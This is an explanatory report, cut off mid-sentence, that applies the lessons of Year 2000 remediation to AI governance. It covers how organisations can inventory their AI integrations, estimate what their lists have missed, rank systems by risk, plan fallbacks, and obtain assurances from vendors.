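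More fields did not guarantee better information. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* explains that in 2026 the European Banking Authority added a check on whether a register's contents make sense, which follows the existing checks on its technical format. Its examples of entries the new check should catch include a supplier called "not applicable" and a parent company with the identification code 9999999DUMMY99999999, presumably typed to get a form accepted. Even an accurate register is a list of contracts, so it may list the maker of a bank's meeting software but not show that the software now contains an AI model.

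### AI that does not reach the list

Three kinds of AI are especially likely to be missing from an inventory. The first is AI that staff use without approval, often called shadow AI. For example, an employee might paste a customer's complaint into a chatbot through a personal account and copy the reply into an email. The chatbot then influences what the employer tells customers, even though the employer never bought it or connected it to its systems.

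AI in vendor features can also be hard to find, because a feature that is on by default may be in use without anyone at the customer having chosen it. AI in contractors' services can be even harder to find. IRS officials told GAO that they had not known ID.me was using AI. Biometric Update's *US agencies not complying with AI laws and rules* cites an earlier GAO finding that agencies were using facial recognition from outside partners without knowing exactly who those partners were.

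Staff can also create agents themselves, since many office products now let them do so without programming. An analyst might build one that reads incoming invoices each morning and updates a spreadsheet that another department uses to plan its payments. It works well, so the analyst tells nobody outside the team. When the analyst changes jobs, the agent may keep running with no one responsible for it. Cambridge researchers had also built some of their own scientific instruments, but a faulty instrument would have inconvenienced only the people who built it.

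The simplest way to look for such systems is to ask people. A survey can establish what an integration is for and who depends on it, but it relies on people knowing that they use AI, being willing to admit it, and understanding that the question applies to them. Some IRS officials knew about the agency's AI rules but didn't know that the rules covered AI bought through a contract.

The alternative is to search an organisation's existing computer and accounting records. Network records show which outside addresses its computers have contacted, including those of model providers. Identity records show who or what has signed in, and what access employees have given to other software. Billing records include invoices, expense claims and charges for using hosted models. The following table compares how well each method might detect five integrations.

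| Integration | Survey | Network records | Identity records | Billing records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claims program that calls a hosted model | Yes, if someone asks its programmers | Yes | Yes, if it uses a managed account | Yes |
| Meeting summaries that a vendor switched on | Only if someone noticed | No: the traffic still goes to the vendor | No: staff sign in as before | No, if the price is unchanged |
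| An employee's personal chatbot account | Only if the employee admits it | On the office network, but not on a phone | No | No |
| An analyst's invoice agent | Only if someone asks the analyst | Perhaps | Perhaps, but its actions may look like the analyst's own | Only if it adds a charge |
| A camera with a model on its own chip | If someone asks the facilities manager | No | No | As a camera, perhaps with no mention of AI |

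Searching records can find systems that people have forgotten or would not admit to using. But a log entry may show only that an account called "svc-claims-02" contacted a model provider 4,000 times on Tuesday, so someone still has to find the owner and ask what the account is for. It therefore makes sense to search first and then question the owners of the accounts that turn up, as well as sending everyone a general survey.

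Contracts are another record worth searching. By May 2025, the IRS had not reviewed its existing contracts for AI, and an official said thousands of documents remained unexamined. Procurement staff warned GAO that a search for "AI" would miss some relevant contracts because contracts describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology that produces it. An official who had tried keyword searches still thought they were feasible. The IRS also had software with an AI function that could search the full text of its contracts, and had listed that software in its AI inventory.

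Neither a survey nor these records would reliably detect the meeting summaries. To find them, an administrator has to check each product's settings and read the vendor's notes on every update, or the organisation has to get an answer from the vendor.

### Estimating what the list has missed

An organisation that has searched for affected systems in two ways can use the overlap between the results to estimate how many it has missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

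Suppose a survey finds 120 integrations, a search of the logs finds 90, and 60 appear in both. The organisation then knows of 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different integrations. The logs contained 60 of the 120 that the survey had found, or half. If the logs contain half of all integrations, and they contain 90, there must be about 180 in total:

total ≈ (120 × 90) ÷ 60 = 180

About 30 integrations would therefore be missing from both lists. With numbers this small, random variation alone means the true total could be between roughly 160 and 200.

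The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that an integration in the survey is as likely as any other to appear in the logs. This is doubtful for AI, because an official project usually has a manager who answers surveys and a proper account that shows up in logs, while an employee's private experiment may have neither. The overlap will then be too large, which makes the estimate too low.

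The error can be serious. Imagine that the organisation really has 250 integrations, 100 official and 150 informal:

| | Actual number | Found by survey | Found in logs | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 100 | 90 | 60 | 54 |
| Informal | 150 | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| All | 250 | 120 | 90 | 60 |

The bottom row has the same 120, 90 and 60 as before, so the formula still gives 180. But the organisation has missed 100 integrations instead of 30, and 96 of those are informal, the kind it knows least about.

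The estimate can also be too high. If the survey mostly reaches programmers and the log search mostly picks up office staff, few integrations will appear in both lists, even if each search was thorough. An overlap of 30 would give an estimate of 360. Poor matching also raises the estimate. An integration may appear as "claims sorting" in the survey but only as "svc-claims-02" in the logs, and if the team fails to match ten such pairs, the overlap drops to 50 and the estimate rises to 216. The two lists must also count the same things over the same period, which would be hard if one team counted the IRS's audit model as one use and the other counted it as three.

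One remedy is to estimate each group separately. In the example, the official integrations give (90 × 60) ÷ 54 = 100 and the informal ones give (30 × 30) ÷ 6 = 150, which add up to the correct 250. This works only because the two searches are independent within each group. The second estimate also depends on six matches, so one more or one fewer would change it considerably.

The estimate cannot account for integrations that neither the survey nor the logs could detect. If vendors had switched on another 40 features without anyone noticing, the counts from both would be the same. The organisation could test for this by searching one department exhaustively, with an administrator checking every product's settings and someone sitting down with each member of staff. If that search finds far more integrations than estimated for the department, the estimate for the whole organisation is probably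 too low as well.

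## Ranking systems and planning for those that fail

Year 2000 teams didn't have enough programmers to repair every faulty system, so they used triage, ranking the systems in their inventories to decide which to repair first, which later and which not at all. They also wrote contingency plans for keeping a service running if its computer system failed or someone switched it off.

### Impact, failure date and repair time

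In its 1997 guide, GAO told agencies to rank systems by how their failure would affect core services. A program that paid pensions ranked above one that printed a staff newsletter, even if the newsletter program had more faulty dates.

The expected date of failure also mattered, because many programs would have to process dates in 2000 before that year began. In 1986, Anderson worked for a bank that was installing accounting software with two-digit years. His manager saw that 180-day deposits would go wrong 180 days before the new century, on 5 July 1999, then 90-day deposits on 3 October, and eventually current accounts. The manager warned his superiors, who told him that the board had approved the software, and he resigned the following February.

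A team could compare each failure date with the time a repair would take. Suppose the bank started on 1 January 1999 and needed nine months to repair and test the deposit program. It would finish on 1 October, two days before the 90-day deposits began to fail but nearly three months after the 180-day deposits did. The bank could avoid those failures by not selling 180-day deposits from July to September. Work on a program that needed four months and would fail on 1 January 2000 could wait until the end of August, even if that program mattered more.

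The Defense Department labeled mission-critical systems "Priority One" if it would not fix them by March 1999, the government's target date. According to Route Fifty's *Defense rethinks Y2K strategy* (1998), the group grew from 34 systems to 69 between May and August 1998. OMB asked agencies to summarize their contingency plan for any system that was going to miss the March target or had been behind schedule in two consecutive quarterly reports.

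### How many systems were mission-critical

Federal agencies first separated mission-critical systems from everything else. Every quarter, OMB told Congress how many systems were mission-critical and how many of those were compliant. Government Executive's *Year 2000 Fix on Schedule* (1997) covered the first count, and Route Fifty's *OMB cracks 2000 whip, might suspend IT funds* (1997) covered the second.

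The number rose in 1997 while agencies were still completing their lists, then fell. OMB (1998) attributed the first large drop to senior managers having "refined their lists". OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1998) gave much the same reason for the next drop, of 514 systems. The list was shorter again in the February 1999 and December 1999 editions of that report.

| Date | Mission-critical systems | Compliant systems | Share compliant | Source |
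|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 7,649 | about 1,600 | 21% | Government Executive |
| August 1997 | 8,562 | about 1,600 | 19% | Route Fifty |
| November 1997 | 8,589 | 2,296 | 27% | OMB |
| February 1998 | 7,850 | about 2,700 | 35% | OMB |
| May 1998 | 7,336 | about 2,900 | 40% | OMB |
| August 1998 | 7,343 | about 3,700 | 50% | OMB |
| February 1999 | 6,399 | 5,045 | 79% | OMB |
| December 1999 | 6,175 | 6,167 | 99.9% | OMB |

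The number of compliant systems nearly quadrupled, so most of the progress was real. But the list lost 2,414 systems, or 28%, after November 1997, which made the percentages look better. Agencies had planned to retire about 5% of their systems, so retirement explains only a small part of the drop.

In *No. of Y2K 'Critical' Systems Drops*, an Associated Press story based on GAO figures, Allbritton (1999) reported that agencies had dropped or redefined 3,323 systems since August 1997, and that compliance in early 1999 would otherwise have been 55.6% instead of 79%. That calculation divides the compliant systems by the August 1997 total, so it counts every dropped system as noncompliant. The 55.6% figure is a lower limit because agencies had merged some of these systems into others or switched them off.

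The GAO figures also start from 9,100 systems in August 1997, whereas OMB had 8,562. Government Executive (1998) reported in March that the Defense Department had reclassified 780 systems as not mission-critical since August, and civilian agencies 470. The total, 1,250, is exactly the difference between 9,100 and OMB's February count of 7,850. Somebody probably subtracted one count from the other, in which case the 1,250 would also include mergers and retirements. The exact number of reclassified systems is therefore unknown, but reclassification and merging together seem to account for most of the fall of between a quarter and a third in the number of mission-critical systems.

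Members of Congress and their staff suspected that agencies were shortening their lists to improve their grades. A staff member for Representative Stephen Horn, whose subcommittee issued the grades, called the changes "a bit suspicious". The Agriculture Department cut its list from 1,239 systems to 353, and its compliance rose from 10% to 65%, while the number of compliant systems rose from about 120 to about 230. The department said that most of the original entries were separate programs it had since consolidated, and the Forest Service alone went from 423 to 17. Horn's subcommittee looked into the matter with GAO and, according to its chief counsel, found no evidence of gaming.

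The lists needed correcting. The Defense Department's inspector general found that six of the department's components had classified all their systems as mission-critical, while three had classified less than 10% that way. In April 1998, GAO found that the department was spending money on less important systems while most of its mission-critical ones were still faulty. The department was still changing its list in September 1999, when it added 33 systems. Government Executive's *Horn* (1999) quotes the congressman describing the department's numbers as "about as consistent as the stock market".

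The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Department Is Working to Improve Accuracy of Reporting Y2K Compliance Status* (1999) found that bureaus had listed noncritical systems as critical and left out important ones. It covers 14 systems that seven bureaus had listed as critical and reported as compliant. Five were not critical. Only three were both critical and heavily dependent on year data, and one of those three was not compliant. Elsewhere, the inspectors found a "critical" system that nobody had run since 1995, while important systems for the 2000 census were missing from the list.

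Ed Yardeni, an economist who expected serious disruption, wanted to stop agencies from changing their lists as the deadline approached. That would have prevented gaming, but it would also have kept the 1995 system on the list and the census systems off it. Publishing each removal with a reason, along with a second percentage based on the original total, would have dealt with the suspicion while still letting agencies correct mistakes.

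### From systems to programmes

A compliant system could still be part of a service that failed. An unemployment payment, for example, depended on federal, state and bank computers. In April 1998, GAO recommended setting government-wide priorities based on the potential harm to health and safety, people's finances, national security and the economy. OMB responded in March 1999 with a list of 42 high-impact programmes, soon expanded to 43, including food stamps, student aid and air traffic control. The lead agency for each programme had to identify the programme's partners and plan with them how to keep it working.

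The results for the new list were much less reassuring. Government Executive's *Agencies' systems pass Y2K test, but programs fail* (1999) reported in June that 14 of 24 agencies had an A or A- for their own systems. The Labor Department was one of them, but its high-impact programmes received a failing grade in September, when Horn considered 36 of the 43 programmes on the list still at risk. In many cases the federal systems worked but those of the states or private partners did not. By mid-December, 99.9% of mission-critical systems were compliant, but only 30 of the 43 programmes, or 70%, were ready. States ran ten of the remaining 13, and the other three were also waiting for outside partners.

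The armed forces made a similar change. *Military Planners Charge Into Year 2000 Theater of Battle* (Ackerman, 1999) reports that the Defense Department had more than 25,000 information systems and, in February 1999, considered 2,387 of them mission-critical. Commanders needed to know which of these a particular operation depended on. To address this, the department used the "thin line", the minimum set of connected systems needed to carry out one task.

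*Using the Lessons of Y2K to Improve Information Systems Architecture* (Brown, Fisher and colleagues, 2000) describes how the joint American and South Korean command traced its "thin lines", the systems its critical tasks depended on. Staff started with standard lists of military missions and narrowed the tasks to 15 that every part of the command agreed were critical. For each task, they followed the information from the first user to the last, through every computer in between. No one knew the whole route, so in many cases the team physically walked it and drew a diagram. The 15 tasks depended on 33 information systems.

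The US European Command worked in the same order for two missions, evacuating civilians and peacekeeping. But in March 1999, GAO found that other Defense plans often lacked a detailed map from systems to functions, and that the department's reporting still dealt mainly with individual systems. Tracing a thin line takes far more staff time than labeling a system "critical", but it can reveal a routine file transfer that everyone had left off the list.

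### How serious the faults were

Cambridge University had a better view than most organisations of what its faults would have done. Its departments ran hotels, clinics and particle accelerators as well as offices. Their returns showed that most systems were fine, and Anderson sorted the rest into five categories:

- **Reset the date.** Staff could correct most of the faulty systems by hand after the New Year. The bulk were PCs.
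- **Doesn't matter.** A 24-hour heart recorder would put the wrong date on its tape, but doctors read the tape straight away, and only their report went into the patient's record.
- **None of the university's business.** These were the instruments that researchers had built for themselves.
- **Patched.** Some systems would have failed without new software, which the suppliers had delivered in time. All the affected major equipment, such as scanners, was in this category.
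- **Replaced.** A few systems would have failed and had no patch. The most expensive were scintillation counters, which measure radioactivity.

Anderson concluded that none of the faults would have seriously affected the university's operations if it had ignored them until January. He found that no fault in the last category would have caused a catastrophe. If an electronic door system failed, for example, someone could fit an ordinary metal lock in half an hour. This is an argument for fix on failure, which means leaving a system alone and repairing it only if it breaks.

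The argument is stronger for the replaced systems than for the patched ones. When Anderson looked for potential catastrophes, he left out the patched equipment, reasoning that the manufacturers had dealt with it anyway. Cambridge could also tolerate delay unusually well, since it could have sent its students home and moved the term, as it had during outbreaks of plague. Anderson did not extend his conclusion to large banks, where he knew of systems they could not trade without.

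Embedded chips caused more alarm than the results justified, partly because nobody had the information to rule them out as a risk. OMB explained that chip makers did not closely track how customers programmed their chips, and that the maker of a security system was unlikely to know whether the chips inside it were compliant. Testing a chip in working equipment was difficult, and a faulty one had to be replaced. Even experts disagreed about where the danger was. Some of Anderson's contacts in the electricity industry thought the central computers would be easy to fix and the remote substations impossible to fix in time, while others thought the opposite.

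The evidence was mostly reassuring. A federal database of building equipment listed over 6,000 products in May 1998, and OMB said 5% of them were non-compliant. By early 1999 it listed more than 10,000, of which about 3% were non-compliant. Some of the non-compliant products would only print "1900" on a report. OMB found very few problems in lifts, and none that affected how they ran.

The early estimates counted devices that failed a compliance test, and many readers took that for the number that would stop working. To estimate the harm, a planner also needed to know what share of those devices used the date at all, what share of those used it for something important, and what share of those had no workaround. If each share were one in ten, a figure invented for illustration, a 5% failure rate would shrink to 0.005%, or one device in 20,000.

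### The four phases of contingency planning

Even a repaired system might fail, because most repairs would not be tested under real conditions until 2000 arrived. Yet many agencies played down contingency plans in early 1998 because they were more concerned with fixing code, according to Nextgov's *GAO offers guidelines for contingency plans*. GAO published a guide that divided contingency planning into four phases.

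In the first phase, initiation, the agency set up a working group that included people from its main business units, and made a named executive responsible for each core process. In the second, business impact analysis, the group assumed that all mission-critical systems had failed, considered outside failures such as power cuts, and worked out the effect on each process. It then set a minimum acceptable level of output for each process and a time limit for restoring it.

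In the third phase, contingency planning, the group chose a fallback, which could be automated, partly automated or manual, and a trigger for using it. Some triggers had to come long before any failure. For instance, if a replacement would take eight months to set up, the agency had to begin by 30 April 1999. GAO also asked for a plan for the days around New Year, which might include shutting down every system on 31 December and restarting them in stages.

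In the last step, testing, staff rehearsed the fallback and checked that it produced enough output, kept data secure and recorded each transaction. When a military satellite system failed on 1 January 2000, the Defense Department used backup procedures that met its most urgent needs for two days.

Anderson's laboratory shows how modest a manual fallback could be. It issued only 200 to 300 cheques a month, or about 10 to 14 each working day, and he thought that staff could write them by hand if the accounting system failed. A plan for this might go as follows:

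1. **Initiation:** the laboratory's accountant takes charge.
2. **Impact analysis:** the accountant finds that most suppliers can wait a month but four need payment within a week.
3. **Planning:** the laboratory keeps a book of blank cheques, a paper ledger and the names of two people who can sign. They start writing cheques if the system is still down at noon on 5 January.
4. **Testing:** one day in November, they pay everyone by hand and enter the payments in the computer afterwards, checking that it does not pay anyone twice.

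The check in November is easy to overlook, but it matters because a fallback that leaves no usable record can cause more trouble after the system returns than during the failure. GAO was not keen on manual replacement because it normally meant hiring and training more staff. Working by hand is much more practical for ten cheques a day than for the 800 million claims a year handled by Medicare, the American health programme.

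### How US and EU rules sort AI by risk

OMB's "high-impact" category for AI is based on people's rights and safety, and the agency using the AI decides whether a use belongs in it. The category is unrelated to the 43 programmes OMB called high-impact in 1999.

The EU AI Act relies more on a list of purposes. AI intended for certain uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing is high-risk unless an exception applies, and so is AI used as a safety component in some regulated products. The provider normally classifies the system. It can treat a listed system as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk and does something limited, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a person's assessment. Software that converts CVs to a standard layout could qualify, but not software that ranks the applicants. The exception never covers systems that profile individuals,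 and a provider that relies on it must document its reasons.

Both approaches have weaknesses. A provider may not know how its customers use a general product. An American agency knows its own use, but it can avoid all seven of OMB's minimum practices by deciding that the use is not high-impact. That gives it a stronger incentive to rank a system too low than agencies had in 1998, when dropping a system from the list improved their percentage.

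It is hard to tell how often anyone deliberately under-classifies a use. A published total of high-impact uses can't reveal this, because it omits wrongly excluded uses and rightly excluded ones alike. The IRS listed three audit uses as one entry, so they share one classification even if their risks differ. That could lead to an error but doesn't prove that one occurred. Overseers had similar suspicions about the Year 2000 lists and found nothing to confirm them, which is a reason not to assume bad faith.

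Waivers and exemptions are easier to check than omissions because a federal waiver and a European provider's reason for using the exception must both be in writing. The Commerce inspection suggests checking for omissions by having someone independent classify a random sample of the uses outside the category and counting how many belong inside it.

### What a ranking of AI integrations has to add

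These categories also leave a deployer with many unranked integrations. Two high-risk systems may differ greatly in urgency, and some systems outside the high-risk category may deserve attention first. A Year 2000 team could rank programs by the service each one supported and the date it would fail. AI integrations rarely have a failure date unless a provider has announced when it will withdraw a model, and the harm an integration could do depends on more than its intended job.

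The reach of a system's permissions is the clearest example. In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation (2026), the attackers prepared for months, holding fake job interviews and taking control of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that this tool, which was Binance's own, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

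If Segal is right, better control of the tool might not have prevented the theft, because such patient attackers could have looked for another way in. The case is still a good reason to rank AI tools by what they can access. Anyone who takes over a tool can try to use whatever permissions its owner gave it, including any it never needed. An exchange that ranked its AI tools by their effect on customers could easily put an internal assistant near the bottom, since it makes no decisions about customers. The EU's high-risk list would not include the assistant merely because it could reach customers' money.

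Speed determines how much goes wrong before anyone steps in. A rough estimate of the loss is:

loss = actions per hour × average loss per action × hours until someone stops it × share that cannot be recovered

If an AI agent makes 200 wrong refunds an hour, worth £30 each, and nobody notices for four hours, it pays out £24,000. A confused employee who makes five an hour would pay out £600 in the same time. If the shop can recover 80% of the agent's refunds, its loss falls to £4,800. But some actions, such as emailing a patient's diagnosis to the wrong address, can't be undone however quickly somebody notices.

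The risk also depends on how many deployers share a model, which no single deployer can see. For example, 300 insurers might use the same hosted model to sort letters, and each might give the task a middling rank because it could tolerate a few days of muddle. If the provider then releases a version that mistakes injury claims for complaints, all 300 may missort claims in the same week, and an insurer that planned to borrow staff from a competitor will find them busy with the same problem. Only the provider or a regulator could rank that risk properly, much as OMB had to rank programmes that crossed agency boundaries.

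### Whether staff could still do the work

An oversight control that stops the AI is of limited use if the organisation cannot manage without the AI. Suppose one of those insurers receives 2,000 letters a day and a trained clerk can sort 200. It would need ten clerks to replace the model. If it has kept three, they can sort 600, and the backlog grows by 1,400 letters a day, or 7,000 in a five-day week.

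The insurer could follow GAO's method and set a minimum acceptable output, for example that every letter about an injury reaches a claims handler within a day. There may be only 300 such letters, but the clerks would have to open all 2,000 to find them, because the model had been identifying them. A separate postal address or a box for claimants to tick would solve this problem if the insurer set it up beforehand.

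A second model could be a cheaper fallback than clerks, but the insurer would have to check that it didn't come from the same provider under a different vendor's name. The insurer would also need to rehearse the switch to its fallback. Cambridge's accountants could have gone back to paper because they remembered how to do it. Five years after an insurer automates its sorting, the three clerks may have retired, and their replacements may never have sorted a letter. A deployer also has to keep rehearsing because it may have to stop its AI on any day, whereas a Year 2000 team could rehearse once, in late 1999, for a known weekend.

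### Ranking four integrations

Suppose a company has four AI integrations: a program that sorts claims letters, an analyst-built agent that copies invoices into a payment-planning spreadsheet, a coding agent, and a tool that summarizes meetings. The company scores each from 1 to 5 on five criteria, with 5 the most worrying. "Impact" is the harm if the integration goes wrong, and "fallback" is how hard it would be for staff to take over.

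| Integration | Impact | Reach of permissions | Speed | Irreversibility | Fallback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims sorting | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Invoice agent | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Meeting summaries | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

Claims sorting ranks first largely because it scored 5 for fallback. Without that column, it would have 11 points, and the invoice and coding agents would have 10 each. So the company should probably start by writing a contingency plan for claims sorting, since tighter permissions would achieve little for a program that can only file letters. The individual scores are therefore more useful than the total, which weights speed and irreversibility equally without good reason.

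The coding agent's scores are based on the assumption that a programmer approves every change before it goes live. Suppose someone checks the agent's account and finds that the agent can release changes without approval. Its reach rises from 2 to 5, which alone would raise its total to 15 and put it second. But a bad change could now also reach customers, so impact rises from 3 to 5, and the change might corrupt their records before anyone notices, so irreversibility rises from 2 to 4. The total is now 19, which moves the coding agent from third place to first.

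It may also be the quickest of the four to fix. If an administrator can remove the permission in an afternoon, the agent's score drops back to 12 points, and the company can return to its plan for the claims letters.

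## Getting reliable assurances from vendors

An administrator can look up what a coding agent's account can do, but a deployer usually has to ask the vendor how it tested its product or which model the product contains. Year 2000 teams had the same difficulty with equipment and packaged software because they rarely had the source code. They wrote to their suppliers and used the replies, known as vendor assurance letters or letters of comfort, to decide whether to keep, repair or replace each product.

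### From the request to the decision

The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) had medical equipment worth almost $3 billion at 711 facilities. On 9 September 1997, it wrote to about 1,600 manufacturers to ask whether their products were compliant. It wrote again in October and November to those that had not answered.

According to GAO, one manufacturer replied that its product for planning radiation treatment could miscalculate the strength of the radioactive source from 1 January 2000, so a patient might receive too much or too little radiation. VHA found that three of its facilities had the product and said it would take the product out of service. The reply was useful because the manufacturer identified a specific product and fault, so VHA could check its inventory for that product.

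VHA sorted the equipment described in the replies into four categories:

- **Compliant:** the equipment would work properly without any change.
- **Conditional-compliant:** it would work after the user did something, such as installing the manufacturer's new software or switching the machine off and on.
- **Noncompliant:** it would not work properly, and the manufacturer offered no remedy.
- **Pending:** the manufacturer had not finished its assessment.

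A group of doctors and engineers checked whether the manufacturers' replies were plausible, and VHA posted them on an internal website. Each hospital then compared its own equipment against them. Staff had to keep returning to the site because some manufacturers changed their answers, in a few cases from compliant to noncompliant.

Most reported faults were minor, such as a wrong date on a printout. But the same error could be dangerous in a machine that sorted its records by date. If a patient had blood sugar readings on 25, 27 and 30 December and 1 January, the newest might appear first, and a hurried doctor could misread the trend.

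By 29 July 1998, after another round of letters, the results were as follows.

| Manufacturer's position | Number |
|---|---|
| All products compliant | 701 |
| At least one product noncompliant | 43 |
| At least one conditional-compliant, none worse | 106 |
| Assessment unfinished | 47 |
| Merged with or bought by another company | 195 |
| No information | 398 |
| Total | 1,490 |

GAO put the manufacturers' response rate to the Department of Veterans Affairs' letters at 73%. The department had claimed 86%, but it had counted letters returned as undeliverable as responses. Nearly 100 other manufacturers had gone out of business, so nobody was left to vouch for their equipment.

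Hospitals could not easily check manufacturers' answers themselves. Some manufacturers told VHA not to experiment with the software in their machines, and a VHA official warned that doing so might void the manufacturer's certification that a device was safe. VHA could then be liable if the device harmed a patient. VHA therefore planned only limited tests of repaired and replacement equipment.

Even clear answers about compliance did not always lead to contingency plans. Three VHA regions had no such plan for 76 of the 89 noncompliant devices they had identified.

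### Why suppliers gave vague answers

Anderson had a worse experience at Cambridge and called getting useful information from suppliers "a nightmare". The typical reply seemed to him to have been written by a lawyer. The supplier believed its systems were compliant but could "give no absolute assurances", offered no warranty that the product was fit for its purpose, and pointed out that it depended on electricity and telephones like everybody else. A department could not use such a letter to decide whether to keep or replace a machine.

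A letter could also come too late. The university worried that the government might restrict telephone service over the New Year, cutting off the burglar alarms in about 30 university buildings. British Telecom wrote that the alarms would keep working, but Anderson received the letter on 11 December 1999, after the university had arranged for extra security staff.

Suppliers had reason to be vague. Suppose a manufacturer tells a hospital that its model 300 infusion pump will work correctly in 2000. If the pump fails, the hospital can use that statement in court. If the manufacturer says only that it takes the problem seriously, the hospital has much less to sue over, and the manufacturer loses little business because the hospital already owns the pump. A supplier could also be unsure about the chips inside its product.

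In its February 1999 report, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found that companies most often said they disclosed so little because they feared litigation and losing a competitive advantage. According to GAO, the President's Council heard that companies also worried about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

Duplicated requests made matters worse. Britain's Department of Health had left the problem to individual hospitals and medical practices, so hundreds of hospitals, medical schools and research institutes wrote to the same manufacturers and received the same evasive answers. If 300 hospitals each write to 100 suppliers, they send 30,000 letters, whereas one central office could send 100 and publish the replies. It could also press harder than a small hospital for a proper answer.

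The same waste was possible in the United States. At a hearing in September 1998, the chairman of a House Veterans' Affairs subcommittee noted that VHA used much of the same equipment as other hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. Yet VHA had not published the replies it had collected from manufacturers, partly because it had not told them that it might. It wrote to them again in June 1998 to say that it intended to publish the replies unless they objected, and by the end of that month two had objected.

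### The British refusal and the American clearing house

The obvious remedy was a clearing house that collected suppliers' answers for any hospital to consult. Britain's Medical Devices Agency, which was responsible for the safety of medical equipment, refused to set one up. In a December 1997 paper, it argued that it could not verify information on so many models and that "it would be irresponsible to disseminate unverified claims" of compliance. Anderson called this a "shocking evasion of responsibility".

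The agency's concern was reasonable, because a hospital might trust a claim more after seeing it on a government list. But hospitals were already receiving unverified claims by post. A published list with a clear warning would have given them the same claims with less work and let them notice when a manufacturer told two customers different things.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, took that approach. In January 1998, its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, wrote on its behalf to about 16,000 manufacturers and said the FDA would publish their answers. The FDA warned on its website that it could not vouch for the accuracy or completeness of the information.

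By 30 July, only 1,975 manufacturers, about 12%, had replied. This figure understates the response because the mailing list included makers of rubber gloves, tongue depressors and spectacles. The FDA later estimated that about 2,300 of the companies could make equipment with a date problem. In October 1999, William Hubbard, a senior FDA official, told Congress that the vast majority of those companies had answered.

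The FDA's list still had large gaps in 1998. GAO found that it omitted 48 of 53 randomly sampled manufacturers that had told VHA their products were compliant, and 12 of 13 that had reported noncompliant products to VHA. An FDA official thought manufacturers had been more willing to answer VHA because it was a large customer that could take its business elsewhere.

The first of GAO's two main criticisms of the clearing house was its lack of detail. A manufacturer whose products were all compliant could say so without naming any of them, so a hospital with an old machine from a company that had since changed hands could not tell whether the statement covered that machine. The department thought hospitals needed model numbers only for faulty products.

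GAO also objected that nobody checked the manufacturers' claims. An FDA division director, his secretary and a biomedical engineer read the replies to see whether manufacturers had answered the questions. The FDA did not ask for test results, even from companies that had repaired faulty devices. The director argued that correcting a date did not change a device's design. GAO disagreed because a correction changes the software and may alter its logic.

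The department considered a manufacturer's certification sufficient and said it had neither the staff nor the time to review test results. GAO then suggested concentrating on critical-care and life-support equipment, particularly devices that manufacturers had repaired or whose status was in doubt. This narrower focus was a good way to handle the staff shortage, but the dispute continued. In July, Route Fifty's *Beat The Clock* (1999) reported that both the FDA and VHA still doubted they had the authority or technical resources to check manufacturers' results.

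The clearing house improved. GAO reported that it added VHA's data in March 1999, and later testified that users could now look up manufacturers that had merged. But 427 entries only referred users to the manufacturer's website. According to *Multiply number of noncompliant items by 5* (1999), GAO staff checked those sites and found about 4,445 noncompliant products, almost five times the previous estimate. Some sites identified each make and model, while others gave only general assurances.

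The FDA eventually checked a sample. It identified 803 manufacturers of devices that could cause immediate harm if they failed, although about 60% made nothing computerised. A contractor visited 80 randomly chosen manufacturers and reviewed their records. By October 1999, the FDA had found no serious problems, though GAO noted that the FDA was following up on one site that had raised a high level of concern in two areas.

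If 5% of such manufacturers had serious problems, a random sample of 80 would have less than a 2% chance of missing all of them. The result was much better evidence than the letters alone. But some companies declined to participate, and a company with something to hide had more reason to decline. The contractor also reviewed the manufacturers' own test records rather than repeating the tests.

Many people used the clearing house. GAO reported about 317,000 inquiries between April 1998 and September 1999, while Hubbard counted 236,691 "hits" from 197,461 users over 17 months, so the two were probably counting different things. Neither number measures how many hospitals changed a decision because of what they read.

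### What the 1998 law protected

Congress tried to make suppliers more forthcoming with the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*, which became law on 19 October 1998. The Act covered almost any communication about Year 2000 readiness, including test results. A written statement received extra protection if its author labelled it a "Year 2000 readiness disclosure".

| What the law protected | What it left exposed |
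|---|---|
| A labelled disclosure: an opponent in a civil case could not use it to prove that its contents were true | Disclosures made in bad faith or fraudulently, and some claims that a supplier was about to break a contract |
| Honest mistakes | Statements that the author knew were false, meant to deceive with or made recklessly |
| Repeating another company's statement with a notice that nobody had verified it | Repeating a statement known to be false |
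| Cooperation between competitors to fix Year 2000 faults or share information about them | Price fixing, boycotts and dividing up a market |
| Answers to a special government request for data, which the government could not release or use in a civil case without consent | The same information, if someone obtained it independently |

Suppose a ventilator manufacturer wrote, in a labelled disclosure, that its model 12 would stop on 29 February 2000. A hospital that sued could not use the disclosure to prove the fault. If the manufacturer instead falsely stated that the model was compliant, a hospital suing over the statement would have to show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases, that the manufacturer had lied or been reckless.

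The hospital could still sue over the ventilator itself. The law did not block claims that rested on more than a statement, and it left most contract rights alone, so a manufacturer whose contract promised a compliant machine still had to supply one. Regulators could still act, and the law did not protect advertisements to consumers or statements in certain financial filings. A law firm warned companies in a note on FindLaw that the protection did not extend to actual failures.

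Two of the provisions dealt directly with the medical-equipment problem. The rule on repeated statements protected anyone who, like the FDA, ran a clearing house and labelled its contents as unverified. The FDA also used the special data request for its 80 visits, so manufacturers could open their records with less fear that they would be used in court.

### How the 1999 law limited lawsuits

The *Y2K Act*, which became law on 20 July 1999, dealt with the failures themselves. Before suing, a customer had to send the supplier a detailed notice. The supplier had 30 days to reply and, if it proposed a repair or mediation, another 60 days to carry it out. If the supplier did not reply within 30 days, the customer could sue immediately.

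The law also limited what a customer could win:

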